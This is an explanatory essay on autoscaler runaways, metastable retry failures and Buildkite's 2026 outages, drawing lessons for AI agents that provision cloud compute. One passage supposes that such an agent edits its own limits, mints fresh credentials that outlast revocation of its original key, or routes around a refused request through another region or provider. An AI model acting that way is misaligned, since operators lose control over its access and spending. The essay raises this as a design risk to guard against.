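# Lessons from autoscaling failures for AI agents that provision their own compute

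## How autoscaling works and what changes when an agent holds the controls

Autoscaling automatically adds and removes computing capacity as demand for a service rises and falls. The software that does this, an autoscaler, measures something such as processor use or response time and keeps it near a target by changing how many machines, or copies of a program, are running. Companies that rent computing from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) pay for what they run, so they use autoscalers to avoid paying for idle machines while keeping enough running that the service doesn't slow down or fail.

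AI agents that run on large language models can now also rent machines, using credentials that let them create servers, open accounts and buy services. Engineers call creating these resources provisioning, and an agent with the credentials to do it is a provisioning agent. Autoscalers and provisioning agents are both prone to runaway provisioning, in which they create far more than the task needs and continue until a limit or a person stops them. Operators have published outage reports about autoscalers for years, but the record for agents is short, so it would be useful to know which lessons from autoscalers apply to agents. That depends on how similar the two kinds of software are.

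### The scaling loop

An autoscaler takes a measurement, compares it with a target, changes the capacity, waits for the change to take effect and repeats. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running software across many machines, has a well-documented version of this loop. *Thoughts on the Buildkite Aug 25 incident*, a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, explains the vocabulary plainly. A cluster is a group of machines. Each machine is a node, and on AWS a node is usually a rented virtual machine (a share of a physical computer that behaves like a whole one). Nodes run pods, and each pod holds one program or a few that belong together. Each program is packaged in a container with everything it needs to run. A service normally runs as several identical pods, called replicas, and adding replicas lets it handle more work.

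The component that sets the number of replicas is the HorizontalPodAutoscaler. Every 15 seconds by default, according to Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, it applies one rule:

desired replicas = ceil(current replicas × current metric / target metric)

Here "ceil" means rounding up to the next whole number. Suppose a service runs 6 pods, the operator wants them 60% busy on average, and they are 80% busy. Then 6 × 80 / 60 = 8, so the autoscaler raises the count to 8. If the load stays the same, the 8 pods will be 60% busy and the autoscaler will leave the count alone. These are percentages of the processor capacity that the operator reserved for each pod, called its "request", not of the whole machine's capacity. The autoscaler also does nothing while the metric is within 10% of the target, which here means between 54% and 66%.

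The waiting step is hard because new pods take time to start. If the loop runs again before they are ready, the 6 old pods are still 80% busy, and a naive use of the rule would turn 8 replicas into 11. When Kubernetes scales up on processor use, it avoids this by counting pods that are not yet ready as 0% busy. The average over all eight is then (6 × 80 + 2 × 0) / 8 = 60%, so it adds no more pods. Kubernetes is similarly cautious about pods whose measurements are missing. It assumes they are 0% busy if it is about to scale up, and exactly on target if it is about to scale down.

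Most of the other defaults favour having too much capacity over having too little. If the operator configures several metrics, the autoscaler uses the one that gives the largest number of replicas. If it cannot read one of them, it may still scale up but will not scale down. Before removing pods, it takes the highest of its own recommendations from the past five minutes, a period called the stabilization window. Scaling up has no such window. A service can add 4 pods or double in size, whichever is more, every 15 seconds, so 6 pods can become 96 in a minute. These defaults make sense for a website, where a shortage turns customers away at once and a surplus only adds to the bill. They also leave little time for anyone to notice a mistaken increase.

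The rule assumes that more pods will bring the metric down, but the formula includes no check on whether they do. If the metric is response time and the delay comes from a slow database that all the pods share, new pods don't reduce the response time. The ratio of metric to target stays at 80 to 60, and the count goes from 6 to 8, 11, 15 and so on until it reaches the maximum number of replicas, which the operator sets in advance.

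### Nodes, repairs and retries

In a second, outer loop, a node autoscaler controls the number of nodes. When the existing nodes run out of spare room, or headroom, Kubernetes accepts new pods but cannot start them, and they stay "pending". The node autoscaler responds by renting more machines, and it later removes half-empty nodes. Kubernetes' *Node Autoscaling* describes two such programs. Cluster Autoscaler adds machines to groups whose make-up the operator fixed beforehand. Karpenter chooses the type of machine itself, within constraints the operator set. AWS's *Scale cluster compute with Karpenter and Cluster Autoscaler* puts Karpenter's launch time at under a minute, but the pod loop may still run two or three more times before the new machine is available.

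The pod loop can measure how busy the pods are, but the node loop adds up the capacity they request, regardless of how much they use. It will therefore rent a machine for a pod that reserves a lot of capacity and leaves it idle. Adding pods costs nothing by itself, but renting machines for them does.

Clusters also run self-healing software, which automatically detects unhealthy components and restarts, replaces or routes around them. The main cases in the Kubernetes overview of self-healing are restarting a failed container, replacing a failed pod in a set, and sending traffic only to healthy pods.

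Health checks, or probes, supply the information for this. Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes* distinguishes a startup probe (has the program finished starting?), a liveness probe (is it still working?) and a readiness probe (can it take traffic now?). If the readiness probe fails, Kubernetes only stops sending traffic to the pod. If either of the others fails, it kills the container and, under the usual settings, restarts it. By default a probe runs every 10 seconds, waits one second for an answer and counts as failed after three misses in a row, so less than half a minute of slow answers can be enough for a restart. An overloaded program and a broken one can both miss a one-second deadline. The maintainers warn that badly configured liveness probes can restart containers under high load, which pushes their work onto the remaining pods.

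Retries are a simpler kind of automation. Most programs that call other programs over a network repeat a request that fails. This works well for a brief glitch, but if the receiving program is overloaded, each retry adds to the load. Engineers therefore combine retries with lengthening pauses (backoff) and with circuit breakers that suspend calls after too many failures. In bad cases, retries keep an overload going after its original cause has gone, which engineers call a metastable failure.

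All of this provisioning ends in calls to the cloud provider's API (application programming interface), which defines the requests that outside software can send. The provider's control plane carries out requests to create, change or remove resources. In *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) liken the API to the system calls of an operating system, because anything a customer can do requires an API call. People usually make these calls through a software library, a command line, the provider's website or an infrastructure template, which is a text file describing the wanted end state, such as three virtual machines on one network behind a firewall. A tool such as Terraform works out which API calls will turn the present state into that one, and makes them. Editing one number in the template can therefore change the request from three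 machines to 300.

### What a provisioning agent is

A provisioning agent consists of a language model, tools it can use, and credentials that a provider accepts. The model only produces text. Suppose a developer asks it to put a web application online. The model writes a tool call, a short structured request to create, say, three virtual machines in Frankfurt. Ordinary software around the model turns this into an API call and attaches the credentials. The provider checks whether those credentials permit the action, creates the machines and starts charging for them. Its reply or error message goes back to the model as text, and the model writes the next call. This continues until the model produces a final answer instead of another call, or something outside stops it. Like an autoscaler, an agent runs in a loop, but no fixed formula determines its next step.

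Yang and colleagues built four prototype agents to provision machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud, one each for the library, the command line, templates and the website. The tasks were to create one virtual machine, three on a shared network, and three connected to a load balancer, which spreads traffic among them. Each task had eight trials with different prompts. The command-line agent succeeded every time and averaged 1.6 actions, while the website agent averaged 46 and succeeded in a third of its trials. The agents used models from the GPT-4 generation, so the success rates are out of date. The gap in the number of actions is still instructive because it has more to do with the interfaces than with the models. An agent that works in code writes much the same text for three hundred machines as for three, whereas one that fills in web forms would need many more actions.

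### Who offers agents these permissions

In November 2025, AWS previewed the AWS MCP Server, which connects agents to its services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving tools to models. The preview gave agents access to over 15,000 APIs, and AWS (2025) listed provisioning virtual machines among its example tasks. The server became generally available on 6 May 2026. AWS (2026) announced that agents can now call any AWS API through a single tool and run Python scripts against AWS services when a job takes several operations. There is no extra charge for the server, but the customer pays for whatever the agents use. The customer's permission settings in AWS Identity and Access Management (IAM) still determine which calls succeed, so a customer can limit agents to very few operations.

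An agent can also start without an account. Since 30 April 2026 the network and hosting company Cloudflare (2026) has let agents open one for their users, start a paid subscription, register a domain name and obtain an API token, which is the credential for later calls. Cloudflare designed the procedure with the payments company Stripe, and it has three parts:

- **Discovery.** The agent queries a catalogue of services and picks what the task seems to need. The user does not have to know the providers or choose among them.
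- **Authorization.** Stripe, where the user has already signed in, vouches for the user's identity. Cloudflare creates an account if the user has none and returns credentials that the agent can use.
- **Payment.** Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token to bill against, so the agent never handles the card number.

The person has to sign in to Stripe, accept Cloudflare's terms and add a payment method if none is on file. Someone who already has a Cloudflare account must also grant access to it. No other step requires a human. By default the agent can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider.

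The default spending limit applies to each provider separately, so an agent that bought from ten providers could spend $1,000 a month without exceeding it. The service, Stripe Projects, has a long list of providers, including the hosting companies Vercel and Netlify and the database companies Supabase and Neon. Stripe advertises it for use with coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code. Its ready-made templates also use E2B and Daytona, which rent out isolated environments for running code, and OpenRouter, which sells access to language models. Together, these services cover most of what an agent would need to set up another agent.

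By December 2026 AWS had made agents the main theme of its annual conference. In *AWS CEO Matt Garman reveals the next cloud platform shift*, Furrier (2026) quotes Garman as calling agents "the super users of the cloud today" and saying that they want their computing infrastructure in milliseconds. Garman is selling to this market, and his phrase doesn't measure how many agents hold broad permissions. AWS also presented limits on agents at the event. Albertson (2026), in *Agents at the center*, quotes Neha Rungta, a director of applied science at AWS: "An agent should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions." One of the new products, IAM for Agents, gives each agent its own identity and logs what it does, according to a Chinese trade-press report, CBINEWS's *当 Agent 成为云端“头号客户”， AWS全栈向智能体原生涅槃* (2026). Older permission systems assigned rights to employees or to fixed machine roles.

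### How agents differ from autoscalers

A typical autoscaler changes one number within a range that someone else set. Karpenter also picks the type of machine, but it does so within set constraints and mainly to make room for pods that are already waiting. A provisioning agent chooses the kind, size, location and quantity of resources, and it may decide that the task also needs a database or an account with another company. A maximum replica count doesn't cover these choices, so an operator has to limit what the agent may do or spend overall, for instance with quotas. A budget alert is not enough, because it sends a notice but doesn't stop the spending.

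An agent may also be able to change its own limits. An autoscaler cannot raise its own maximum, but in Kubernetes anyone with the right permission can edit that setting, and an agent that manages the cluster may well have that permission. Some agents can also create credentials. Stripe Projects generates credentials for the services an agent adds, and AWS has APIs for creating users and access keys. If an agent has made new keys, cancelling its original key does not necessarily end its access.

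When load falls, an autoscaler removes the pods and nodes it added earlier. Machines that an agent creates stay, and cost money, until somebody deletes them. An agent that has finished its task or crashed halfway will not return to delete them unless someone has arranged for that.

An operator can also calculate in advance how an autoscaler will respond to a given measurement, as in the example of 6 pods becoming 8. The operator can't do this for an agent. Yang and colleagues repeated each task because their agents behaved differently from trial to trial.

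An agent may have an advantage over an autoscaler because it can reason about whether to stop. The autoscaler with the slow database keeps adding pods because it acts only on a ratio. An agent could read the database's logs, see that more pods are pointless and delete the ones it had added. Even the early prototypes sometimes retrieved error logs after repeated failures and corrected their mistakes. But while an autoscaler stays at its maximum once it gets there, an agent can also use its reasoning to get around a limit. It may treat a refused request as one more obstacle to the task and try another region, machine type or provider.

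## Why scaling and retry loops run away: models and incident surveys

Ordinary programs also retry failed requests, and their retries can keep a service overloaded for hours. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) gave such overloads a common name and a framework. The paper draws on a decade of running very large systems, and its examples are simplified versions of failures at Facebook.

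The framework has three states. In the stable state, the load is low enough that the system recovers by itself from a temporary overload. In the vulnerable state, the system handles its normal load, but a temporary overload can push it into the third state, metastable failure, where it stays overloaded and completes very little useful work. A trigger, such as a surge of requests or a broken network link, starts the overload. A feedback loop, called the sustaining effect, keeps it going after the trigger has gone.

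*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) restates their retry example, in which a database can handle about 300 requests a second and receives 280. If a network fault cuts the database off for ten seconds, 2,800 requests are waiting when the link returns, and the last will wait more than nine seconds longer. If the programs that sent them allow only a second or two for an answer, they will already have sent each request again. With one retry for every request, the database receives 560 requests a second, which is more than it can handle.

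The network is now working again, and users are sending 280 requests a second, as they were before the fault. The overload continues because retries cause delays, which lead to more retries. AWS engineer Brooker describes this condition in *Metastability and Distributed Systems* as "Up, but down. Working, but broken." The database is running at full capacity, but mostly on requests whose senders have stopped waiting.

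To end the overload, the operator has to stop the retries or bring new requests below 150 a second, so that the total stays under 300 even if every request fails once. The boundary between the stable and vulnerable states is also 150 requests a second. At 280, the database was well inside the vulnerable range, although it would have looked healthy on an ordinary day.

Operators routinely run systems in this range because it is cheaper. Staying below 150 requests a second would leave half the database's capacity idle. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a cache, a fast store of recent answers. If the cache handles 90% of requests, a database limited to 300 requests a second can support a service that receives 3,000. If the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database.

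Retries look similarly harmless because, as Brooker points out, adding them lowers the everyday error rate. A team that watches only that rate may add more retries and make the system more vulnerable. Brooker agrees with most of the framework but thinks the paper overstates its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew of such failures.

### How retries multiply

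A request usually passes through several programs, and each may have its own retry rule. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter in the company's book on running reliable services, describes a case in which code in the user's browser calls a frontend server, which calls a backend, which calls a database. If the browser code, frontend and backend each make up to four attempts, one user action can cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on the database. A provisioning agent that repeats a failed tool call adds another layer above the retries already built into the software it uses. If the agent also made up to four attempts, the total could reach 256.

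A small excess of traffic can start an overload. In another of Google's examples, which is simplified, a backend can take 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100, or 1% too many. It rejects 100, which come back a second later on top of the next 10,100. It then rejects 200, then 300.

Crashes make recovery harder still. Suppose a group of servers is healthy at 10,000 requests a second and starts to crash at 11,000. Reducing the load to 9,000 will probably not stop the crashes, because the servers still running also have to handle the requests that would have gone to the crashed ones. If only a tenth of the servers are healthy, Google estimates that the load would have to fall to about 1,000 before the group could recover. Software can keep restarting the others automatically, but each one then receives far more requests than it can handle and soon fails again.

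On a cloud that charges by use, the customer also pays for retries. In *RetryGuard*, Tavori, Bremler-Barr and colleagues (2025) call the resulting cost a self-inflicted "Denial-of-Wallet", by analogy with denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic.

### A model of load and capacity

Huang and colleagues turned the framework into a model with two quantities that change over time. The load, L, is the work that arrives each second. The capacity, C, is the work the system can do each second. The system is overloaded when L is at least C.

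The model separates the effects of outside events from those of feedback. "Organic" load includes surges from users, and system load adds retries. Organic capacity reflects losses such as a broken machine, and system capacity also reflects any further loss that feedback causes.

A trigger can raise the load or lower the capacity. The earlier framework mostly assumed a rise in load, but in several real outages a bug or a configuration change had cut capacity while demand stayed the same. Feedback can also act on either side. It can create more work, which Huang and colleagues call workload amplification, or reduce the system's ability to do work, which they call capacity degradation amplification. They have an example of each combination, two from real services and two from the laboratory:

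| Trigger | Feedback adds load | Feedback reduces capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Load rises | A surge at Spotify caused failures, and programs retried the failed requests | A load test at Twitter lengthened queues, which used up memory and slowed the service |
| Capacity falls | In a laboratory test, a slowed database caused timeouts and retries | In a laboratory test, a cache lost its contents, and the overloaded database answered too slowly to refill it |

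The boundary of the stable state follows from the worst that the feedback can do:

stable threshold = normal capacity / (w_L × w_C)

Here w_L is the largest factor by which feedback can multiply the load, and w_C is the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. If the normal load is below the threshold, the system recovers from any trigger once the trigger ends. For the database above, w_L is 2 and w_C is 1, so the threshold is 300 / 2 = 150. Allowing two retries instead of one would lower it to 100. If programs retry without limit, there is no stable region.

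Above the threshold, recovery depends largely on how long the trigger lasts. Huang and colleagues prove that the system will still recover if, when the trigger ends, feedback has multiplied the load by less than the ratio of normal capacity to normal load. (If feedback also reduces capacity, the combined effect must stay below this ratio.) For the database, the ratio is 300 / 280, or about 1.07, so the guarantee no longer holds once retries have added about 7% to the load. This could happen within seconds.

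Their experiments show how narrow the margin can be. They ran a MongoDB database on three machines with about 6,200 successful requests a second. The client waited three seconds for each answer and retried up to four times. They then took away part of the main machine's processor capacity for a short time:

- A cut of 78% for ten seconds did no lasting damage.
- A cut of 80% for ten seconds caused a metastable failure. Attempts peaked at around 20,000 a second, successful requests fell by about 90% to 600, and the database did not recover during the 500-second run.
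- A cut of 80% for nine seconds did no lasting damage.
- A cut of 80% for ten seconds did no lasting damage when the normal load was about 30% lower.

A difference of one second, or of two percentage points of processor capacity, was enough to turn a brief slowdown into a lasting failure. An operator who had tested only the 78% capacity cut would have concluded that the system was safe.

At Twitter, a feedback loop formed without retries when engineers ran a peak load test on a core service during a busy day. The queue grew, and the waiting requests took up memory, so the service spent more time on garbage collection, which frees memory that is no longer needed. Garbage collection uses the same processors as the requests, so requests slowed down and the queue grew further. The operators cut the load several times, but even at more than 20% below a level the service had handled earlier, the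 share of successful requests kept falling. It stayed below the company's target until they restarted the service.

### What the incident reports show

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures. The Twitter case, which two of the researchers knew from working there, brings the total to 22 failures at 11 organizations. The 22 include at least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages in the decade before the survey.

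Retries sustained 11 of the 21 public cases, more than any other mechanism. Engineers' errors and hidden bugs accounted for around 45% of the triggers. About 35% of incidents involved a surge in load, and many had more than one trigger. Outages most often lasted four to ten hours, but one at IBM lasted over three days. In over 55% of the cases, operators recovered with the help of load shedding, which means refusing some work so the rest can finish. Others restarted servers, added capacity or changed a policy, and many combined several measures.

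In one of the largest cases, on 7 December 2021, a planned capacity increase at AWS set off a hidden bug and overloaded an internal network. Connections timed out, programs retried them, and the disruption lasted more than nine hours. Buildkite's outages also involved scaling up too far.

Some repairs made later failures more likely or more severe. In 2014, storage servers in the AWS database SimpleDB overloaded a locking service with retries, then stopped retrying and removed themselves from service. Engineers blamed the difficult recovery on the servers giving up too soon and decided that the servers should keep retrying, but in the model, unlimited retries strengthen the loop. Another AWS database, DynamoDB, had a similar failure in 2015, when storage machines kept requesting membership data without backing off. After a retry storm in 2013, Spotify engineers began logging much more detail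 about failed requests. In the next incident, this logging added work to each retry and worsened the overload.

The survey is good evidence that metastable failures occur in many kinds of system, but its percentages are less reliable. The public reports come from organizations that chose, or felt obliged, to publish them, and mostly concern severe outages. Many contain little technical detail. Huang and colleagues classified the reports using their own judgment and marked several cases as only plausible. They also looked for retries and load shedding as signs of a metastable failure, so their method probably raised the share of cases with those features.

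The figure of 4 in 15 covers only major AWS outages, so it doesn't show how often retry rules or autoscalers go wrong in general. An autoscaler that rented too many machines without interrupting the service would probably never appear in such a sample. The survey also predates AWS's October 2025 outage, in which automatic repair made recovery harder.

### Throttling, adding servers and changing the order of work

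Brooker favours autoscaling as a remedy for overload where it is available, and in the model more capacity raises the stable threshold. But Huang and colleagues warn that adding capacity this way may be very expensive. If a cache that answers 99% of requests fails, the systems behind it may suddenly receive 100 times their usual load. Huang and colleagues leave open whether an autoscaler could add machines quickly enough, and some services cannot easily scale because they store data that must stay consistent.

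In the retry example, the database would need capacity for more than 560 requests a second, twice what users are sending. An autoscaler that counts retries along with new requests would treat all 560 as demand. If it managed to add enough capacity, answers would arrive on time and the retries would stop. The customer would then pay for a database twice as large as necessary until the autoscaler scaled it down.

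In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, several of whom work at AWS, calculated how long a system takes to recover from overload. Their simplest case is a server that completes an average of 10 requests a second and receives 9.5. Clients time out after nine seconds and retry up to three times, and the queue holds up to 100 requests. In a simulation, they raised arrivals to 20 a second for 200 seconds. The queue was still full ten minutes after they returned arrivals to 9.5 a second.

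Without retries, the same server would recover. It completes 0.5 more requests per second than it receives, so a queue of 100 would empty in about 200 seconds. With retries, recovery depends on the length of the queue. A request that joins behind 90 others waits about nine seconds, which is the time limit, so the client sends it again. Short queues therefore still tend to shrink, but retries tend to keep long ones from clearing.

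To study this without simulating every setting, Alvaro and colleagues built a Markov chain, a model that moves randomly between states with known probabilities. Each state is defined by the number of requests in the system and the number waiting for a retry. They adjusted the model to match short simulations because, without adjustment, its results sometimes differed noticeably from theirs.

In this model even a full queue eventually empties, so a metastable failure is not permanent. The system is metastable if it quickly reaches either a nearly empty or a nearly full queue from any other state, but takes far longer to move between those two. One test for this is to check the eigenvalues of the matrix of transition rates. One eigenvalue is always zero, and in a metastable system a second is very close to zero. The closer it is, the longer the system stays stuck.

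The model predicts that reducing arrivals from 9.5 to 8 a second brings a rapid recovery, and a simulation confirmed this. Increasing the server's speed also shortens recovery. With the other settings fixed, the system was metastable only when the server's speed was between about 9.5 and 10.5 requests a second, so a small increase would be enough to move it out of that range. This is probably because the queue holds only 100 requests, so at 11 a second even the last one waits only about nine seconds. A longer queue would need a larger increase.

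Those results overstate the benefit of autoscaling, because the model treats added capacity as an immediate increase in speed. A real autoscaler has to rent a machine and start the software while retries keep arriving. Throttling can take effect almost at once, but it turns some users away.

Plenty of spare capacity doesn't guarantee safety either. In a second example, based on an industrial service, Alvaro and colleagues connected two servers in a row. Requests arrived at only 0.5 per second, and the second server could complete 2.8 per second. In their model, the system still took an estimated 10 million seconds, or almost four months, to settle into its long-run behaviour. The clients could make six attempts at the first server and four at the second. In the worst case, that turns 0.5 requests per second into 12, more than four times what the second server can handle.

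*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that load and capacity describe the symptoms, and that the underlying problem is often scheduling, the order and timing of work. It distinguishes a metastable fault, a weakness in how components interact, from the failure that may follow.

They define a fault by measuring how far each component is from a good state. For a server, the distance might be the number of requests beyond what it can handle in one step. For the program that sends retries, it might be the number of overdue answers. A component's actions never increase its own distance. A fault exists if the components form a loop in which each can increase the next one's distance or fail to reduce it. For example, a retry lengthens the server's queue, and the server then spends time answering retries of requests it has already answered, which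 answers none of the requests still waiting.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that, under their definitions, a system without such a circle cannot have a metastable failure. The reverse does not hold, because a system can contain a fault and still recover if the helpful actions come before the harmful ones for long enough.

For a retry storm, they suggest that the server handle original requests before retries, or that clients wait longer before each successive retry. Handling original requests first would be enough in the database example. The database could answer all 280 new requests each second on time, so their senders would have no reason to retry, and it could use its remaining capacity of 20 requests a second to clear the backlog. The operator would not have to turn users away or rent more capacity.

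This depends on whether the database can distinguish retries from new requests. Load still matters, because the database couldn't answer 310 new requests a second in any order. But the example shows that an autoscaler may double the capacity of a system that already had enough.

### When new capacity arrives too late

Delay can make an autoscaler run away even without retries. Suppose a service has 10 replicas, each twice as busy as it should be, so the Kubernetes formula correctly gives 20. The new replicas take time to start, and until then the original 10 stay just as busy. A simple autoscaler that checks again before they are ready multiplies 20 by 2 and gets 40, and at the next check it gets 80.

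If the autoscaler checks every 15 seconds and replicas take 40 seconds to start, it will have ordered 80 before any of the first batch can help, although the service needed only 20. Each extra check during the wait doubles the order, so a modest increase in start-up time can cause a very large surplus. An agent would make the same mistake if it created a server, could not reach it a few seconds later and decided to create another.

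When Kubernetes scales up on processor use, it counts unready replicas as 0% busy. This prevents this error, but only if a "ready" replica can do its full share of work. Google notes that programs are often slower just after they start, while they open connections, compile code or fill an empty cache. If a replica passes its readiness check and then works slowly, Kubernetes no longer counts it as 0% busy, so the average may stay high.

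The default limit on scaling speed would not prevent the growth from 10 to 20, 40 and 80, because it allows a service to double at every check. It would slow a larger jump, such as from 10 to 50, but only the maximum replica count would stop the doubling.

Delay can also make capacity swing up and down. Farahbakhsh and colleagues obtained an internal report on such an incident at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A cluster manager was supposed to keep a minimum number of servers active. Each active server sent it regular heartbeat signals. If they stopped, the manager put that server to sleep and woke an idle one to replace it.

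After several servers crashed, the others had more work and became too busy to send their heartbeats on time. The manager treated them as failed and put them to sleep. This took effect almost immediately, but waking a replacement took longer because it involved provisioning virtual machines. Meanwhile, fewer active servers shared the load, so more of them missed their heartbeats and the manager put them to sleep too. When the replacements started, they were also overloaded. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed machines had recovered.

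The trouble came from removing old capacity before the new capacity was working. Each replacement made sense by itself, since a silent server may well be dead. The network was not losing messages, and the cause was not apparent in the code of either the servers or the manager.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues redesigned the manager so that it wakes a replacement first and delays the sleep command. The delay must exceed the time it takes to wake a server plus the heartbeat timeout. If waking takes 60 seconds and the timeout is 10, the manager must wait more than 70 seconds. If it waited just over 60, the first replacement would come before the removal, but another ordered a few seconds later might not.

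They proved that this design recovers after any temporary series of crashes. The proof covers a simplified cluster in which servers stop being overloaded as soon as enough of them are active. A real server may first have to clear a backlog, and it could keep missing heartbeats while it does.

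## Outages and bills caused by scaling up too far

Buildkite, which runs software builds and tests for other companies, had two outages in August and September 2026 in which its autoscalers added far too many pods. In both, the extra pods overloaded a shared service that did not grow with them.

### 25 August: pods that were slow to start

In Buildkite's August outage, an autoscaler requested capacity again because its first request had not yet been filled. Buildkite had spent four months moving its software from ECS, an AWS container system, to EKS, an AWS system that uses Kubernetes. According to the incident report that Buildkite (2026) published two days after the outage, it had also recently split its pool of background workers, programs that do jobs such as sending notifications, so that urgent notifications had their own pool. The engineers gave each pool the original pool's high maximum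 number of replicas so that neither would run short, and planned to lower the limits later. Until then, the total number of workers could grow to twice the old maximum.

At 22:44 UTC the company released a new version of an application. A release temporarily adds pods, because Kubernetes starts some new ones before removing all the old ones. This time the new pods used up the spare room on the existing machines. Some background workers were scaling up at the same time, and their pods had to wait while the cluster rented more machines. Waiting pods do no work, so the measurements that had prompted the increase did not change, and the autoscalers requested even more pods.

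Buildkite does not name those measurements. Scaling on processor use should not cause this error, because Kubernetes then takes unready pods into account. The workers may have been scaling on something else, such as the length of a queue. The maximum replica count would normally have limited the damage, but it was set too high to help much. Surfing Complexity points out that it isn't clear whether the number of workers ever reached that maximum.

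The sudden growth overloaded CoreDNS, the cluster's name service, which programs use to look up the network addresses of databases, queues and other components. CoreDNS ran on three pods and did not scale automatically. It kept answering about as many queries a second as before, but the time to process each one rose from under 1 millisecond to about 780 milliseconds. Unanswered queries piled up in memory until all three pods exceeded their memory limits and Kubernetes restarted them. The restarted pods faced the same demand, plus retries of the failed queries, and could not recover. This resembles the metastable failures in the incident survey, where retries also helped sustain the overload.

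From 22:47, customers could not create new builds through the website or the main API. Engineers ended the outage by pausing releases, starting more CoreDNS pods with more memory, and adding machines to run them. The new pods were working by 23:12, and the company's services had cleared the backlog by 23:16.

CoreDNS had been getting slower as the cluster grew. A faulty monitoring query hid the trend, and recent speed improvements in Buildkite's applications offset the delay, so nobody noticed. The company had planned to autoscale CoreDNS but had not treated this as urgent. *Surfing Complexity* therefore describes the outage as a case of both too much autoscaling and too little.

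The same blog suggests scaling one service up sharply and watching the rest of the system, a test that might have exposed the problem. Engineers usually test a service by sending more traffic to pods that are already running, which does not reproduce the extra work for other services when hundreds of pods start at once.

Afterwards, Buildkite increased CoreDNS from three pods to twelve and raised each pod's memory limit from 512 MiB to 2 GiB. It also promised automatic scaling for CoreDNS, better alerts, and a review of other critical services that lacked tested capacity. It did not list any change to the workers' autoscalers or their maximums. The repairs made a second CoreDNS failure less likely, but an autoscaler could still scale up too far and overload something else.

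Buildkite had reason to be wary of low maximums. *Surfing Complexity* reports many cases in which a limit set too low left a service overloaded. During the AWS outage of October 2025, Buildkite itself could not add enough capacity for its normal traffic because AWS was failing to launch new machines. The company does not say whether this influenced the limits it chose in 2026.

### 9 September: pods that used up the connections

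The next runaway scale-up came 15 days later and involved Redis, an in-memory data store. Several Buildkite services shared one group of Redis machines, and AWS limited each machine to 65,000 connections.

The move to Kubernetes had made connections scarcer. Buildkite had replaced its large containers with more, smaller ones, which it expected to respond faster and more predictably, but each container opened its own set of connections, so the total went up. The engineers had modelled this increase but, by their own account, had not allowed for it properly before finishing the move earlier that week. On a normal day, the services were using around 60–80% of the available connections.

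The service that ran away handles requests from Buildkite's "agents". These are not AI agents but programs that collect build jobs and upload the results. Buildkite (2026) published a timeline of the outage, with all times in UTC:

- **18:43:10.** Errors rose as connections to one Redis machine timed out. Programs tried to reconnect, and their retries used up that machine's allowance for tracking connections. It began to refuse new ones, which slowed requests to the agent service.
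- **18:43:30.** The autoscaler responded to the slower requests by starting more pods. Their number doubled within a minute, and each new pod opened more Redis connections.
- **18:44:00.** Several Redis nodes reached the limit of 65,000 connections. Requests slowed further, so the autoscaler added still more pods.
- **18:50:00.** The service reached its configured maximum, about five times the number of pods it had started with. Growth stopped, and the autoscaler could start to remove pods.
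- **19:10:00.** The error rate was back to zero.
- **19:20:00.** The pod count was lower but still high. Redis was working again, and customers saw the service recover.
- **20:02:00.** A routine release temporarily added more pods. Redis was still under strain, so requests slowed down and the autoscaler added further pods on top of those from the release.
- **20:28:00.** The main services recovered for the second time.

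There were two feedback loops. Failed connections led to retries, which made more connections fail, and slow requests led to more pods, which opened more connections and slowed requests further. Buildkite does not explain what caused the first timeouts.

The configured maximum stopped the growth, which is good evidence that such a limit works in a real incident, at least against an autoscaler that cannot change it. The increase took about six and a half minutes, so a person would have had to act very quickly to stop it sooner. Buildkite's first public notice of a problem came at 19:07, 17 minutes after the increase had ended.

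It is less clear why the service then recovered. Buildkite says the autoscaler could start removing pods once their number stabilized, but Redis was still short of connections at that point. Engineers were also adding Redis nodes, which eventually increased connection capacity by 33%. The company doesn't say when the new nodes came into use, so they may have helped too.

The maximum stopped the pods from multiplying but was too high to protect Redis, as the load-and-capacity model helps show. Suppose the agent service normally held half of all the connections (Buildkite has not published the real share). Five times as many pods would then triple the total, because half of the connections would grow fivefold and the rest would stay the same. To be sure of avoiding an overload, normal use would have to stay below a third of capacity, but it was 60–80%. The additional Redis nodes would lower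 it to about 45–60%, which is still too high.

The safe maximum number of pods depends on the resources they share. If each pod kept 50 connections to a Redis node, the node could serve no more than 1,300 pods, counting every service that used it and any extra pods started during a release. Two teams could each set a sensible maximum for their own service and still exceed the node's limit together.

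Other fixed limits can cause the same trouble. In March 2023, the monitoring company Datadog lost 60% of its computing capacity (Bernaille, 2023, *2023-03-08 incident*). During the recovery, pods scaled up so quickly that they hit a limit on network addresses.

### What Buildkite changed in September

The release at 20:02 was routine, and on most days nobody would have noticed it. Errors had been at zero for almost an hour, but the first runaway had left too many pods and connections in place, so the release caused an outage. The second period was worse for the agents than the first. Up to 24.7% of their requests failed, compared with 11.2% in the first, and jobs waited up to ten minutes instead of three.

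Each change in the pods required new settings for the software that directs traffic around the cluster. The flood of new pods also caused so many of these updates that the network began to drop data, and some jobs got stuck. Customers had to cancel and restart those jobs by hand.

Buildkite paused releases during the second failure. It then made several changes before resuming them:

- It raised the level of use at which the agent service scales up, so that a brief slowdown no longer adds many pods.
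- It lengthened the stabilization window for scaling up, so that pods arrive in smaller steps.
- It reduced the number of extra pods that a release can create.

The company also moved the two largest parts of the agent service back to the older container system while it studied the connection problem. It is reviewing the connections per container and the scaling limits together so that the applications cannot open more connections than Redis can handle.

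Unlike the August repairs, these changes act on the feedback loop itself. Applying them in August to the background workers involved in that runaway would not have prevented the September outage, which involved a web service with its own settings. Buildkite would have had to treat August as a warning about all its autoscalers. The review it promised after the first outage might have identified Redis as a weak point, but Buildkite does not say how far the review had got.

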